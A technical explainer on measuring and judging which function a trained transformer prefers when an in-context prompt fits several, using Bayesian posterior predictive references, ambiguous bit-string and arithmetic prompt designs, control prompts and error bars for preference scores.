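# Which function a trained transformer prefers when its prompt fits several: how to measure the preference and judge it

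## What it means for a transformer to prefer one function over another

A transformer is a type of neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers. If its input, called the prompt, contains a few worked examples, a transformer can often apply their pattern to a new case. When the examples fit more than one pattern, something besides the examples has to determine the answer, and machine-learning researchers call this *inductive bias*.

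Both $2x$ and $2^x$ fit the pairs in the prompt 1→2, 2→4, 3→?. For the input 3, $2x$ gives 6 and $2^x$ gives 8, and the pairs alone don't determine which answer is right. The function $x^2 - x + 2$ also fits the pairs and gives 8. In fact, for any third output, there is a polynomial of degree at most two that passes through all three points. So whatever a model answers, it favours some functions over others that fit the prompt equally well.

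### One prompt and the words for it

A *function* assigns one output to each input. A *template*, also called a hypothesis class, function class or task family in papers, is a family of functions of one form with free parameters. For example, $ax$ and $a^x$ are two templates, and the pair 1→2 forces $a = 2$ in both. The prompt is *ambiguous* because at least two candidates fit it. A query of 3 is a *disambiguating query* because $2x$ gives 6 and $2^x$ gives 8, whereas a query of 2 can't distinguish them because both give 4.

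*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) defines *in-context learning* as a model's ability to take such a prompt and produce the output for the new input without any change to its parameters, the weights set during training.

Suppose the model gives 6 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.2, and spreads the rest over other tokens. We then say that it *prefers* $2x$ to $2^x$ on this prompt, meaning only that it gives 6 a higher probability than 8. The printed answer would usually be 6, which doesn't show that 8 had a probability of 0.2. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) uses ambiguous integer sequences built from eight function templates with two constants each. On these, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of that period, almost always gave substantial probability to valid continuations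 other than the one it printed.

The remaining terms come from Bayesian statistics, and they need an assumption about where prompts come from. Suppose three quarters of all sequences follow $ax$ and one quarter follow $a^x$, and that in both templates $a$ is a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. These proportions make up the *prior*, the probabilities of the candidates before any example is in view. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed examples, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the *posterior*. Each template gives 1→2 a probability of 1/10 and, once $a = 2$, makes 2→4 certain, so

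$$P(ax \mid \text{pairs}) = \frac{\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac1{10}}{\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac1{10} + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac1{10}} = \tfrac34 .$$

The two pairs fix $a$ completely and leave the odds between the templates exactly where they were. To get a prediction, average the candidates' answers with the posterior as weights. This average is the *posterior predictive*:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_f p(y \mid x, f)\, p(f \mid D),$$

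where $D$ stands for the pairs, $x$ for the query and $f$ for a candidate function. Here it puts 0.75 on 6 and 0.25 on 8.

A network whose answers match these numbers need not contain a literal prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the trained model as approximating the input-output map that Bayes' rule would define, without applying the rule to an explicit prior. The network also need not choose a template and then apply it. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, argue that recognising the task and solving it are intertwined, since the weighted average does both at once. *Template selection* means favouring one template over others that fit the same prompt. It is therefore a matter of degree, and it is *implicit* when it shows only in the predictions.

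### Where the Bayesian reading came from

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explained how a network trained only to continue text can learn from examples in a prompt. They traced the ability to the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it can infer the kind of document. The same inference leads the model to answer "Polish" when a prompt pairs Einstein with German and Gandhi with Indian, then names Marie Curie. Xie and colleagues treated the kind of document as a hidden *concept* and the model's output as the posterior predictive distribution, averaged over concepts.

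Prompts made of separate examples look unlike the training text, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". "An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" studies an artificial training distribution, a mixture of hidden Markov models (processes in which unseen states generate the visible tokens). It proves that the prediction still becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided each example carries more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples can obscure. Because the theorem concerns many examples, it helps little when a prompt contains only two pairs and two functions fit them equally well. The preference between those functions still depends entirely on the prior.

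Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on prompts of the form $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \ldots$ instead of text, drawing a new $f$ for each prompt from a class such as the linear functions of 20 inputs. On functions absent from training, the model's normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, close to that of least squares, the optimal method for this problem. The model could not have done this by recalling a function from training, because even the best match among the 32 million drawn would have left an error of about 0.2.

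When Garg and colleagues' prompts contain fewer than 20 examples, they are ambiguous within a single template, since infinitely many linear functions fit. They found that the model's answers very nearly followed the function with the smallest weights, which assigns no weight to directions the example inputs do not cover. A Bayesian would make the same predictions given their training distribution, in which weights are drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero.

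Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, started with a prior they wanted a network to use. They drew a dataset from the prior, hid a label, trained a transformer to predict it, and repeated this many times. The posterior predictive has the lowest expected loss on this task, so training pushes the network towards it. They checked this on Gaussian processes, priors over curves for which the posterior predictive has an exact formula. The network's means and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones.

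*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the literature by whether a model selects a function it learned in pretraining, as in the account of Xie and colleagues, or learns a new one from the prompt, as in the experiments of Garg and colleagues. The prompt 1→2, 2→4 is harder to classify this way. Choosing between $ax$ and $a^x$ is selection between known templates, but whether the function with $a = 2$ is known or new depends on which values of $a$ the training sequences included.

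### Two sources of bias

"The inductive bias of a transformer" can mean two things. The first is the tendency of training to end at some weights rather than others that would fit the training data equally well. This tendency comes from the architecture, its random starting weights and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) uses the phrase this way, and says that the field cannot yet compare architectures precisely without trying them out. The second is the tendency of the trained model to read an ambiguous prompt one way rather than another. This depends heavily on the *training mixture*, the distribution over templates and parameters that generated the training sequences. If one copy of an architecture is trained on sequences that mostly follow $ax$, another is trained on sequences that mostly follow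 $a^x$, and both learn their mixtures well, the first will favour 6 and the second 8.

Panwar and colleagues ran a version of this comparison with functions built from waves of different frequencies. Neural networks in ordinary training are known to favour low frequencies, but this model showed no preference in context when all frequencies were equally common in its training data. It favoured low frequencies when they dominated the data. *Simplicity bias*, the tendency to favour the simpler of the hypotheses that fit, may therefore come from the data even when it seems to come from the network. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the broader claim that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch.

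The shape of the training mixture matters as well as its contents. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) find that heavy-tailed mixtures, in which extreme tasks are less rare, help a model identify the right task when test conditions shift, but make it generalise worse when training data is scarce. They support their theoretical analysis with experiments on numerical tasks.

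The two sources can be separated by when the learning happens. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) treats the untrained architecture as a kind of prior over predictors. During training, the network has to find the Bayesian predictor for its mixture. Within each prompt, the trained model then has to find the parameters of the sequence at hand. In the running example, the network learns during training that there are two templates in proportions of three to one, and it learns from the prompt that $a = 2$.

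The rest of this report covers the trained model's behaviour, and discusses architecture and optimisation as possible causes mainly when the model's answers depart from what the mixture predicts. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) give a clear example of such a departure in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*. They trained a small transformer on sequences that follow either a shift $x + c$, counted modulo 16, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the 16 symbols. With the numbers 0 to 15 as tokens, the uncertainty in the model's predictions differed from the Bayesian value by 0.12 bits on average. When the symbols' meanings changed from one sequence to the next, with a header giving their order, the difference was 1.28 bits. Renaming symbols doesn't change a Bayesian's posterior over the templates, so Dalal and colleagues attribute the larger error to the procedure the network had learned.

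*Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) offers a hint about when such effects appear. Its experiments trained versions of GPT-2, an older language model, that differed only in how many attention heads (the units that let one position draw on others) used a sigmoid function. This choice hardly affected how well the models predicted text like their training text, but it had a considerable and uneven effect on how well they predicted unfamiliar text. The experiments didn't measure which of several functions the models favoured, so the parallel is loose.

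### Three questions about one answer

For the model that puts 0.75 on 6 and 0.25 on 8, one can ask which function it favours, whether the split agrees with Bayes' rule under a stated prior, and whether the model predicts unseen examples well. These questions are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

The model's probabilities show which function it prefers, at least when $2x$ and $2^x$ are the only candidates. Judging whether the model agrees with Bayes also requires a prior. A split of 0.75 to 0.25 is exactly right under the mixture above but too lopsided under an even one. Since every split between 6 and 8 matches some prior, the claim that a model "is Bayesian" on this one prompt is meaningless until someone specifies the prior, preferably before looking at the model's answer. The known training mixture provides that prior for a small transformer, but no one can write down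 the mixture for a large language model.

Whether the model predicts well depends on where the test prompts come from. A standard score is the log loss, $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the correct output, in bits. Suppose the model was trained on the three-to-one mixture and matches the posterior predictive perfectly. Compare it with a predictor that always splits evenly:

| Rule behind the test prompts | Loss of the model that matches Bayes | Loss of the even split |
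|---|---|---|
| $2x$ in three quarters, $2^x$ in one quarter | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| always $2x$ | 0.42 bits | 1 bit |
| always $2^x$ | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The model agrees with its Bayesian reference in every row, but in the last row it does worse than chance. Müller and colleagues state that the theory makes Bayesian inference valid provided that the prior fits.

Even in the first row, any predictor that sees only the two pairs loses at least 0.81 bits. A model that put 0.9 on 6 would lose 0.94 bits there. The extra 0.13 bits are its *gap to Bayes*. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a model's total error in the same way, into the uncertainty of the task itself and the gap between the model and the best possible predictor.

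Feder and Urbanke produced the case in the last row of the table in a trained network. Their training tokens were 64 labels, each standing for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and each half of the pair followed its own Markov chain (the next value depends only on the current one). A transformer trained on such sequences learns to treat the halves separately, as does the Bayesian reference, which is given the mixture. For the test, they scrambled the labels with a fixed random permutation that neither predictor was given. Under the original mapping from labels to pairs, the halves were no longer independent, so a predictor that can only fit two separate chains keeps incurring extra loss however long the sequence runs.

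In the harder of two settings, after 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss was 2.309 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the true source. The Bayesian reference's loss was 2.299 bits higher than that same predictor's. The transformer and the reference therefore differed by only about 0.01 bits per token, though both predicted badly. Feder and Urbanke add that similar losses do not establish that the network computes a posterior.

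A transformer can also predict well while disagreeing with the Bayesian reference. Panwar and colleagues found that transformers trained on sufficiently diverse tasks could handle classes of function absent from their training data. A Bayesian predictor whose prior gives those functions zero probability cannot infer them from any prompt, so the transformers did well here by departing from the reference.

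## Building prompts that several functions fit

Ambiguous prompts seldom arise by chance, because most examples that fit one candidate function rule out the others. An experimenter has to choose the candidate functions first, then list the inputs on which they all give the same output. The experimenter draws the prompt's examples from that list and the queries from the inputs on which their outputs differ.

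Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, applied this procedure to strings of bits. One of their candidates copies the first bit. The other takes a majority vote among three bits, for instance the second, fourth and fifth. With five bits there are 32 possible inputs, which fall into four groups:

| First bit | Ones among bits 2, 4 and 5 | Copy gives | Majority gives | Number of inputs | Role |
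|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | examples |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | examples |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | queries |
| 0 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 | queries |

The two functions agree on 16 inputs and differ on the other 16. If someone drew eight examples at random from all 32 inputs, with repeats allowed, the chance that both functions fit all eight would be 1 in 256. If the first bit were one of the voting bits, the functions would agree on 24 inputs and differ on only 8, leaving fewer to use as queries.

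In the prompt 11010→1, 00100→0, 10011→1, 01000→0, every example fits both copying the first bit and taking the majority bit. The functions differ on the query 10001, where copying the first bit gives 1 and taking the majority gives 0.

### Functions that nobody listed

Majority vote and "copy the fourth bit" both fit the four examples and give 0 for that query, so an answer of 0 does not show that the model took a majority vote.

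Accidental fits are rarer in prompts with more examples. Suppose the examples are all different and half of them have each label. "Copy the second bit" then fits about 29% of prompts with four examples and under 5% of prompts with eight. The percentages are the same for copying the fourth or fifth bit. A script can check each prompt against a list of simple rival functions and discard prompts that too many of them fit.

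Even so, ambiguous examples can't rule out every other function, however many the prompt includes. A function on five bits has 32 outputs. Showing all 16 inputs on which the two candidates agree fixes 16 outputs and leaves the other 16 free, so $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ functions still fit. Some are about as natural as the two candidates. For example, the majority of bits one, two and four fits all 16 examples. It matches copying on 8 of the disputed queries and the original majority on the other 8, so a model that followed it perfectly would look undecided between the two candidates.

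The results therefore need a "neither" category. When there are many possible outputs, a single answer can match neither candidate function. A refusal also belongs in this category. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) reports an example in which the prompt paired Cat with 10 and Fish with 25, then asked for Bird, and ChatGPT replied that infinitely many rules fit. (The intended rule multiplies the number of letters by the first letter's place in the alphabet and adds 1, which gives 9 for Bird.) When the only outputs are 0 and 1, every valid answer to a query on which the candidates disagree matches one of them, so only the pattern of answers across queries can reveal a third function.

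A model can also answer by similarity, without following any short rule. Suppose the prompt contains all 16 agreeing inputs, and the model looks at the examples that differ from the query in one bit and gives their most common label. For 12 of the disputed queries, two of these neighbours have the label that copying would give and one has the majority's. For the other 4, where bits two, four and five are all equal, the only neighbour has the majority's label. The model would therefore score 75% for "copy the first bit" without treating the first bit differently from the others. Results for those 4 queries should be reported separately, because they would show the model giving the majority's answer every time.

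*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) separates generalising by rule from generalising by similarity by adding one example. Colour and shape both predict an object's label in the original examples, and the added example shows that shape makes no difference. A learner that looks for a rule then classifies a new object by colour. A learner that counts shared features stays as undecided as before, because the added example shares no feature with the new object. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) adapted this test to transformers trained on synthetic data. These models generalised entirely by similarity from examples in the prompt, but by rule from what they had learned in training. Further training on sequences that required rules removed the difference, so we can't assume either kind of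 generalisation in a model whose training is unknown.

### Choosing the templates

The five-bit candidates are two single functions, but most experiments compare whole templates. Templates can be *nested*, meaning one contains the other. For example, Dalal and colleagues' shifts modulo 16 are a small subset of the one-to-one mappings of 16 symbols.

Deora and colleagues built a nested pair of templates from linear functions of 20 inputs, where the smaller template contains only functions whose last 10 weights are zero. With 10 to 19 examples from a function in the smaller template, exactly one function in that template fits, but infinitely many in the larger one do. With 20 or more examples, that function is the only one in either template that fits.

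Nested templates are useful for testing whether a model prefers the simpler explanation, but the examples themselves favor that explanation. After one pair, a shift predicts the second output with certainty, whereas under an arbitrary one-to-one mapping the right output is one of 15 equally likely possibilities. Dalal and colleagues calculate that if the two templates start out equally probable, the odds favor the shift by 15 to 1 after two pairs and by 210 to 1 after three. A prompt with three pairs still fits both templates, but it is barely ambiguous to a Bayesian who started with even odds.

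For a non-nested comparison, the same researchers used mappings of 12 symbols. One template contains the mappings that swap symbols in pairs, so that a→b implies b→a. The other contains the mappings that move symbols in cycles of three, so that a→b implies b→c for some third symbol c. The templates share no mappings, but each contains at least one that fits the examples a→b and d→e.

Here the query has to be an earlier output. If the prompt contains a→b, the query b must give a under swapping and cannot give a under a three-cycle. A symbol that has not yet appeared would be a poor query, because each template spreads its probability over many outputs. Simplicity still gives some advantage when the templates are not nested. There are 10,395 swapping mappings and 246,400 three-cycle mappings, so each swapping mapping gets a larger share of its template's probability.

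### Choosing the examples and their labels

More examples rule out more of the functions that the experimenter didn't list, but in a nested design they also add evidence for the smaller template. It is therefore better to vary the number of examples and report the preference at each value, as Deora and colleagues did, than to test only one prompt length.

The examples should have balanced labels. If every example had the label 1, "always answer 1" would fit too, and even a milder imbalance can bias a language model towards the more frequent label. Each function's predictions should also be balanced across the queries. If copying predicted 1 on every query, a model biased towards 1 would appear to prefer copying. Language models can also favour the most recent label, so the examples should be in a random order that changes from prompt to prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning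 with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used 16 shuffled examples, eight for each label, and adjusted the model's label probabilities for its general bias towards one label.

Renaming the symbols removes associations that the model brings from training. It also removes a shortcut in the five-bit task, where a model can "copy the first bit" by repeating a token from the query. With *foo* and *bar* as labels, it would have to translate the bit first. But renaming can also hide the pattern a template depends on, as happened with Dalal and colleagues' shifts when the symbols' meanings changed with every sequence. Their transformers still handled swaps well, and the uncertainty in their predictions stayed within 0.01 bits of the Bayesian value on average. Recognising a swap only requires noticing that a symbol has appeared before. An experimenter who renames symbols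 afresh in each prompt should therefore choose templates that depend only on relations between symbols, such as repetition, or keep the renaming fixed, since the transformers also handled shifts well under a fixed renaming.

### Control prompts

A model that copies the first bit on every ambiguous prompt, as GPT-4 mostly did, may prefer copying, or it may be unable to work out a majority vote from examples. Control prompts, which only one candidate function fits, help distinguish these explanations.

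*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in words. The pairs Japan→Tokyo and France→Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", but for the query USA, "capital" gives Washington and "largest city" gives New York. The pairs Australia→Sydney and Turkey→Istanbul fit only "largest city". If a model answers New York after those pairs, it can use "largest city" when the examples fit only that function.

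For the five-bit task, Deora and colleagues describe drawing control examples from inputs on which the majority differs from the first bit, so every label in a control prompt is the opposite of the first bit. The rule "flip the first bit" therefore fits these examples as well as the majority does, and it gives the same answer as the majority on every query where the majority and the first bit differ. High agreement with the majority on these prompts doesn't establish that GPT-4 could compute a majority.

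Mixing the two halves of the table fixes this. The control prompt contains eight agreeing inputs and eight disputed ones, all labelled by majority vote. The agreeing inputs rule out flipping the first bit, and the disputed ones rule out copying it. Eight disputed inputs remain for queries. A second control labels the same inputs by the first bit. If a model does well on both controls, its choice on ambiguous prompts of the same length is unlikely to come from an inability to follow the other function. If it scores 60% on the majority control, consistently choosing the first bit on ambiguous prompts is much weaker evidence of a preference.

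Nested templates allow only half of this check. Since the larger template contains the smaller, no prompt can fit the smaller one alone.

Tong and colleagues also varied the share of distinguishing examples continuously. Their candidate functions were addition, subtraction and multiplication of two numbers modulo 17 (counting restarts at 0 after 16). The three functions give three different answers on 242 of the 289 possible inputs, and all three agree only on (0,0). Each example's input came from those 242 with probability $\lambda$ and was (0,0) otherwise. Labels were wrong 5% of the time.

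With this noise, a single contradicting example makes a candidate function less probable but doesn't eliminate it, so the experimenter can measure evidence in degrees and one odd label can't decide the result. In this setting, each example adds $7.8\lambda$ bits of evidence on average for the true task against either rival, so at $\lambda = 0$ a prompt of any length adds none.

Transformers trained to identify the task showed the same dependence, though they needed more examples than Bayes' rule does. After eight examples with $\lambda = 0.25$, they put 45% of their probability on the wrong tasks, compared with 7.5% for the exact calculation. With $\lambda = 1$, they put 6% on the wrong tasks. A similar series for the five-bit task, with zero, one, two or more disputed examples in the prompt, would show how much contrary evidence a model needs before it switches from its preferred function.

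### When every example is (0,0)→0

In another experiment, Tong and colleagues used examples that gave no evidence for one operation over another. Every example in the prompt was (0,0)→0, without noise, so all three operations fit it perfectly. The queries came from inputs on which the three operations give different answers.

Only the instructions that accompanied the examples could then point to a task. Each instruction was a short list of numbers rather than words. Two of the numbers gave evidence about the operation, and two only distinguished one version of an instruction from another. To find out whether a repeated instruction counts as one piece of evidence or many, Tong and colleagues varied the number of instruction slots separately from the number of distinct instructions in them.

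They tested prompts in pairs. Both members of a pair had the same length, the same examples, the same query and the same pattern of repetition, but the instructions favoured addition in one and subtraction in the other. The measure was the difference between the two prompts in

$$m = \log p(\text{subtraction's answer}) - \log p(\text{addition's answer}).$$

Because the examples are uninformative and everything else is equal, this difference measures only the influence of the instructions. Any fixed preference for addition cancels out, so the experiment doesn't measure which operation the model prefers by default. To measure that preference, an experimenter could keep the (0,0)→0 examples, drop the instructions and read off the three answers directly. The other 14 possible outputs would count as "neither".

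The networks differed only in how instructions varied within their training sequences. In one group, all slots held copies of a single instruction; in another, each slot held an independent one; and in a third, the number of distinct instructions varied. For each additional distinct instruction, the measured difference grew by 0.00003 in the networks trained on copies (statistically indistinguishable from zero), by 0.00033 in those trained on varying numbers of distinct instructions, and by 0.00123 in those trained on independent instructions. The number of slots had no detectable effect after controlling for the number of distinct instructions.

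The three groups fall in the order expected if the networks had learned when repetition is informative. But the largest slope is only about a thousandth of 1.31, the log-likelihood ratio that a single matching instruction carries by the design of the task. The experiment supports the claim that training shapes how a transformer counts repeated evidence, but not that these networks add up evidence at the Bayesian rate.

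### The preference score and its error

For two candidates $A$ and $B$, the *preference score* for $A$ is the share of disputed queries on which the model answers as $A$ predicts:

$$S_A = \frac{\text{disputed queries with } A\text{'s answer}}{\text{all disputed queries}}.$$

$S_B$ is defined in the same way, and the remainder, $1 - S_A - S_B$, is the share of queries on which the model gives neither function's answer. Refusals and invalid answers belong in the denominator. Otherwise, a model that refuses 90 queries out of 100 and gives $A$'s answer to the other 10 would get $S_A = 1$.

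Suppose a model gives $A$'s answer to 70 of 100 queries. If the queries are independent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} = 0.046$, and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 61 to 79%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for large sets of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation behind it when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The choice makes little difference here, since Wilson's interval, a common alternative for small samples, runs from 60 to 78%. With the same score on 50 queries, the number of prompts in Deora and colleagues' test of GPT-4, the simple formula would give 57 to 83%.

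Independence is the more serious problem. It is cheap to write 10 prompts and ask 10 queries about each, but an accident in one prompt, such as an unlisted rival that happens to fit, affects all 10 answers. A standard correction, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also uses, multiplies the variance by

$$1 + \rho(m - 1),$$

where $m$ is the number of queries per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers that share a prompt. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the variance grows by a factor of 3.7 and the interval widens to 53 to 87%. If $\rho$ were 1, there would in effect be only 10 observations, and the interval would include 50%. Miller found standard errors up to three times the naive ones when he made this kind of correction on an existing reading test, in which many questions shared a passage.

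Since $\rho$ is usually unknown, the practical method is to resample by prompt. This means drawing as many prompts as the experiment had, at random and with replacement, keeping all the answers to each, and computing the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a function for this. Resampling can't make up for a shortage of prompts. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for cluster-corrected errors, which tend to be too small below that. A hundred prompts with one query each are therefore much more useful than 10 prompts with 10 queries each.

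Queries in the five-bit task are also dependent because there are only 16 disputed inputs. A hundred queries use each disputed input about six times, and a model may respond unusually to a particular string. Seven-bit strings provide 64 such inputs.

When the answer is a single token, an experimenter can avoid the part of the error that comes from sampling the model's answers. Miller advises scoring each query by the probability the model gives to the answer. Recording only the most probable token also removes the randomness, but it counts a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

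All of these intervals describe one trained model. A claim about what transformers prefer after a certain kind of training must also account for differences between training runs. Tong and colleagues trained five networks for each condition and resampled by network as well as by prompt. Their 44,800 measurements per condition still come from only five independent training runs.

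## Computing what a Bayesian would predict

We need a reference to judge whether a preference score of 70% for one function is too high or too low. A Bayesian predictor provides one by giving the probability of each answer under a stated prior. It is a natural standard for a trained transformer because the ordinary training loss is lowest when the network's predictions equal the posterior predictive.

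### Why training favours the posterior predictive

Suppose we generate each training sequence by drawing a new function from the training mixture, then drawing the examples $D$, the query $x$ and the correct output $y$. The network receives $D$ and $x$ and assigns a probability $q(y \mid x, D)$ to each possible output. Several functions in the mixture can produce the same prompt, so its correct output can vary between sequences. With the three-to-one mixture of $ax$ and $a^x$, the prompt 1→2, 2→4, 3→? continues with 6 three times out of four and with 8 otherwise. Those frequencies are the posterior predictive, $p(y \mid x, D)$. The network therefore trains on samples from the posterior predictive without anyone having to calculate that distribution.

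On a single prompt, the expected log loss splits into two sums:

$$\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{q(y)} \;=\; \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)} \;+\; \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

The first sum on the right is the loss of the posterior predictive, which the network cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$. It is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the network reaches the lowest possible loss only by predicting $p$.

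If $q$ puts 0.9 on 6 and 0.1 on 8, the second sum is $0.75\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.9} + 0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.1} = 0.13$ bits, the gap to Bayes calculated earlier for this model. Müller and colleagues, and Feder and Urbanke, show that the gap also equals the KL divergence when both are averaged over all prompts in the mixture. An experimenter can therefore measure the average gap by subtracting the Bayesian's average loss from the model's, or by averaging the KL divergence. Averaging the KL divergence is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which output came next.

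Comparing only the entropies of the two distributions (their overall uncertainty) is a weaker test. A model that put 0.25 on 6 and 0.75 on 8 would have the right entropy, but its KL divergence would be 0.79 bits. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses entropy as a diagnostic because such coincidences are unlikely in its tasks, and confirms the match with KL divergences.

The Bayesian prediction also depends on the loss. Panwar and colleagues trained their networks to output a single number and minimise squared error. The best output under that loss is the mean of the posterior predictive, which in the running example is $0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 8 = 6.5$. Neither function gives that answer. Even if such a network matches the Bayesian reference perfectly, we learn less about its preference than we would from a network that outputs probabilities.

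### What the argument requires

*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) lists three conditions for recovering the exact posterior predictive: unlimited training data, a network able to represent it, and training that finds the optimum. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately.

The condition on what a network can represent fails for transformers without positional information in which every token attends to every other. Attention takes weighted averages, and the average of three identical examples equals the average of one, so these networks cannot count repeated inputs. They therefore cannot match a posterior that depends on the count, however long they train.

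Feder and Urbanke found apparent failures of both capacity and training on a source in which 16 labels stand for pairs of values and the assignment changes with every sequence. Quadrupling a two-layer network's training reduced its gap to Bayes only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, which suggests a limit on what two layers can represent. Doubling an eight-layer network's training reduced its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, so that network could still improve with more data.

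Even if all three conditions hold, the result covers only prompts that the training mixture can produce. A prompt with probability zero contributes nothing to the training loss, and Bayes' rule doesn't define a posterior for it. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained 100 small neural networks (not transformers) to output 0 for input 0 and 1 for input 1. All of them learned this, but their outputs for inputs between 0 and 1 varied with the random starting weights. Adding a little noise to the training inputs, so that values in between also occurred, made those outputs much more predictable.

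Rare prompts cause a milder version of the same problem. In another experiment, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained a transformer on step functions and tested it on data that were less and less probable under that prior. Its predictions stayed close to the posterior at first, but then it began copying the nearest example's output.

A small average gap between the network's predictions and the Bayesian's doesn't establish that they match on ambiguous prompts, because those prompts can be rare in training. If a network is trained on the two five-bit functions with random inputs, for example, only 1 in 256 prompts with eight examples would fit both. If its predictions on those prompts differ from the Bayesian's by a KL divergence of 0.5 bits, its average loss after eight examples rises by only 0.002 bits. The experimenter should therefore compute the gap on ambiguous prompts separately.

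The test functions must also come from the training mixture. If every test prompt follows $2x$, the model that puts 0.9 on 6 loses 0.15 bits and the reference loses 0.42, so the gap is negative. Feder and Urbanke warn that this can happen whenever a test fixes some of the parameters. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) covers the general case, splitting the extra loss under a different test distribution into the network's gap to the posterior predictive, the posterior predictive's loss from not knowing the function, and further terms for the change of distribution, including a penalty for test tasks that the training prior excluded.

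### Averaging over templates

When the mixture contains several templates, it helps to group the functions in the posterior predictive by template. Write $M$ for a template. Then

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_M p(M \mid D)\; p(y \mid x, D, M), \qquad p(M \mid D) = \frac{p(M)\,p(D \mid M)}{\sum_{M'} p(M')\,p(D \mid M')} .$$

Each template makes its own prediction, and the reference averages these predictions. A template's weight is proportional to its prior probability times its *marginal likelihood*,

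$$p(D \mid M) = \sum_{f \in M} p(f \mid M)\; p(D \mid f),$$

which is the probability of the examples averaged over all functions in the template. For templates with continuous parameters, an integral replaces the sum. Panwar and colleagues derive the same weighted average for mixtures of regression problems.

These formulas assume that every template draws its inputs from the same distribution, so the probability of the inputs cancels. If training sequences from one template tended to contain larger inputs, a large input would be evidence for that template before any output appeared, and the reference would have to include that evidence.

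By the chain rule of probability, the marginal likelihood $p(D \mid M)$ equals the probability the template assigns to the first output, times the probability it assigns to the second output given the first pair, and so on. Its negative logarithm is therefore the template's total log loss on the examples. Feder and Urbanke compute the weights of their source families this way. If two templates have equal priors and one has a total loss three bits lower, its weight is $2^3 = 8$ times the other's.

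When both templates fit, the smaller one gains because a template with many functions has to spread its probability over many possible sets of outputs, which leaves less for the set that occurred. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) writes the marginal likelihood as the template's best fit times an *Occam factor*. For a single continuous parameter, the Occam factor is roughly the width of the range the data leave plausible divided by the width of the range the prior allowed. If the prior allowed slopes across a range of 10 and the data narrow this to 0.1, the factor is 1/100. A second parameter narrowed to the same degree would reduce it to 1/10,000.

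Being small doesn't help a template that fits badly. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) illustrates this with three models. The simplest makes very specific predictions, the most complex spreads its probability thinly over many possible data sets, and the model in between gives the observed data the highest probability.

In this sense, "simple" describes how the prior spreads its probability, regardless of the formula's length. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) points out that the penalty depends on the chosen prior. In the running example, $a$ ranged over ten values in both $ax$ and $a^x$, so both templates had an Occam factor of 1/10 and the odds stayed at three to one. If $a$ ranged only from 1 to 5 in $a^x$, that template's factor would be 1/5. The weights would then be $\frac34 \cdot \frac1{10}$ for $ax$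 and $\frac14 \cdot \frac15$ for $a^x$, and the posterior of $ax$ would fall from 0.75 to 0.60, even though both formulas would be unchanged and still fit the pairs perfectly.

A network that matches the reference also has this preference for smaller templates, so Feder and Urbanke use the architecture only to explain departures from the reference.

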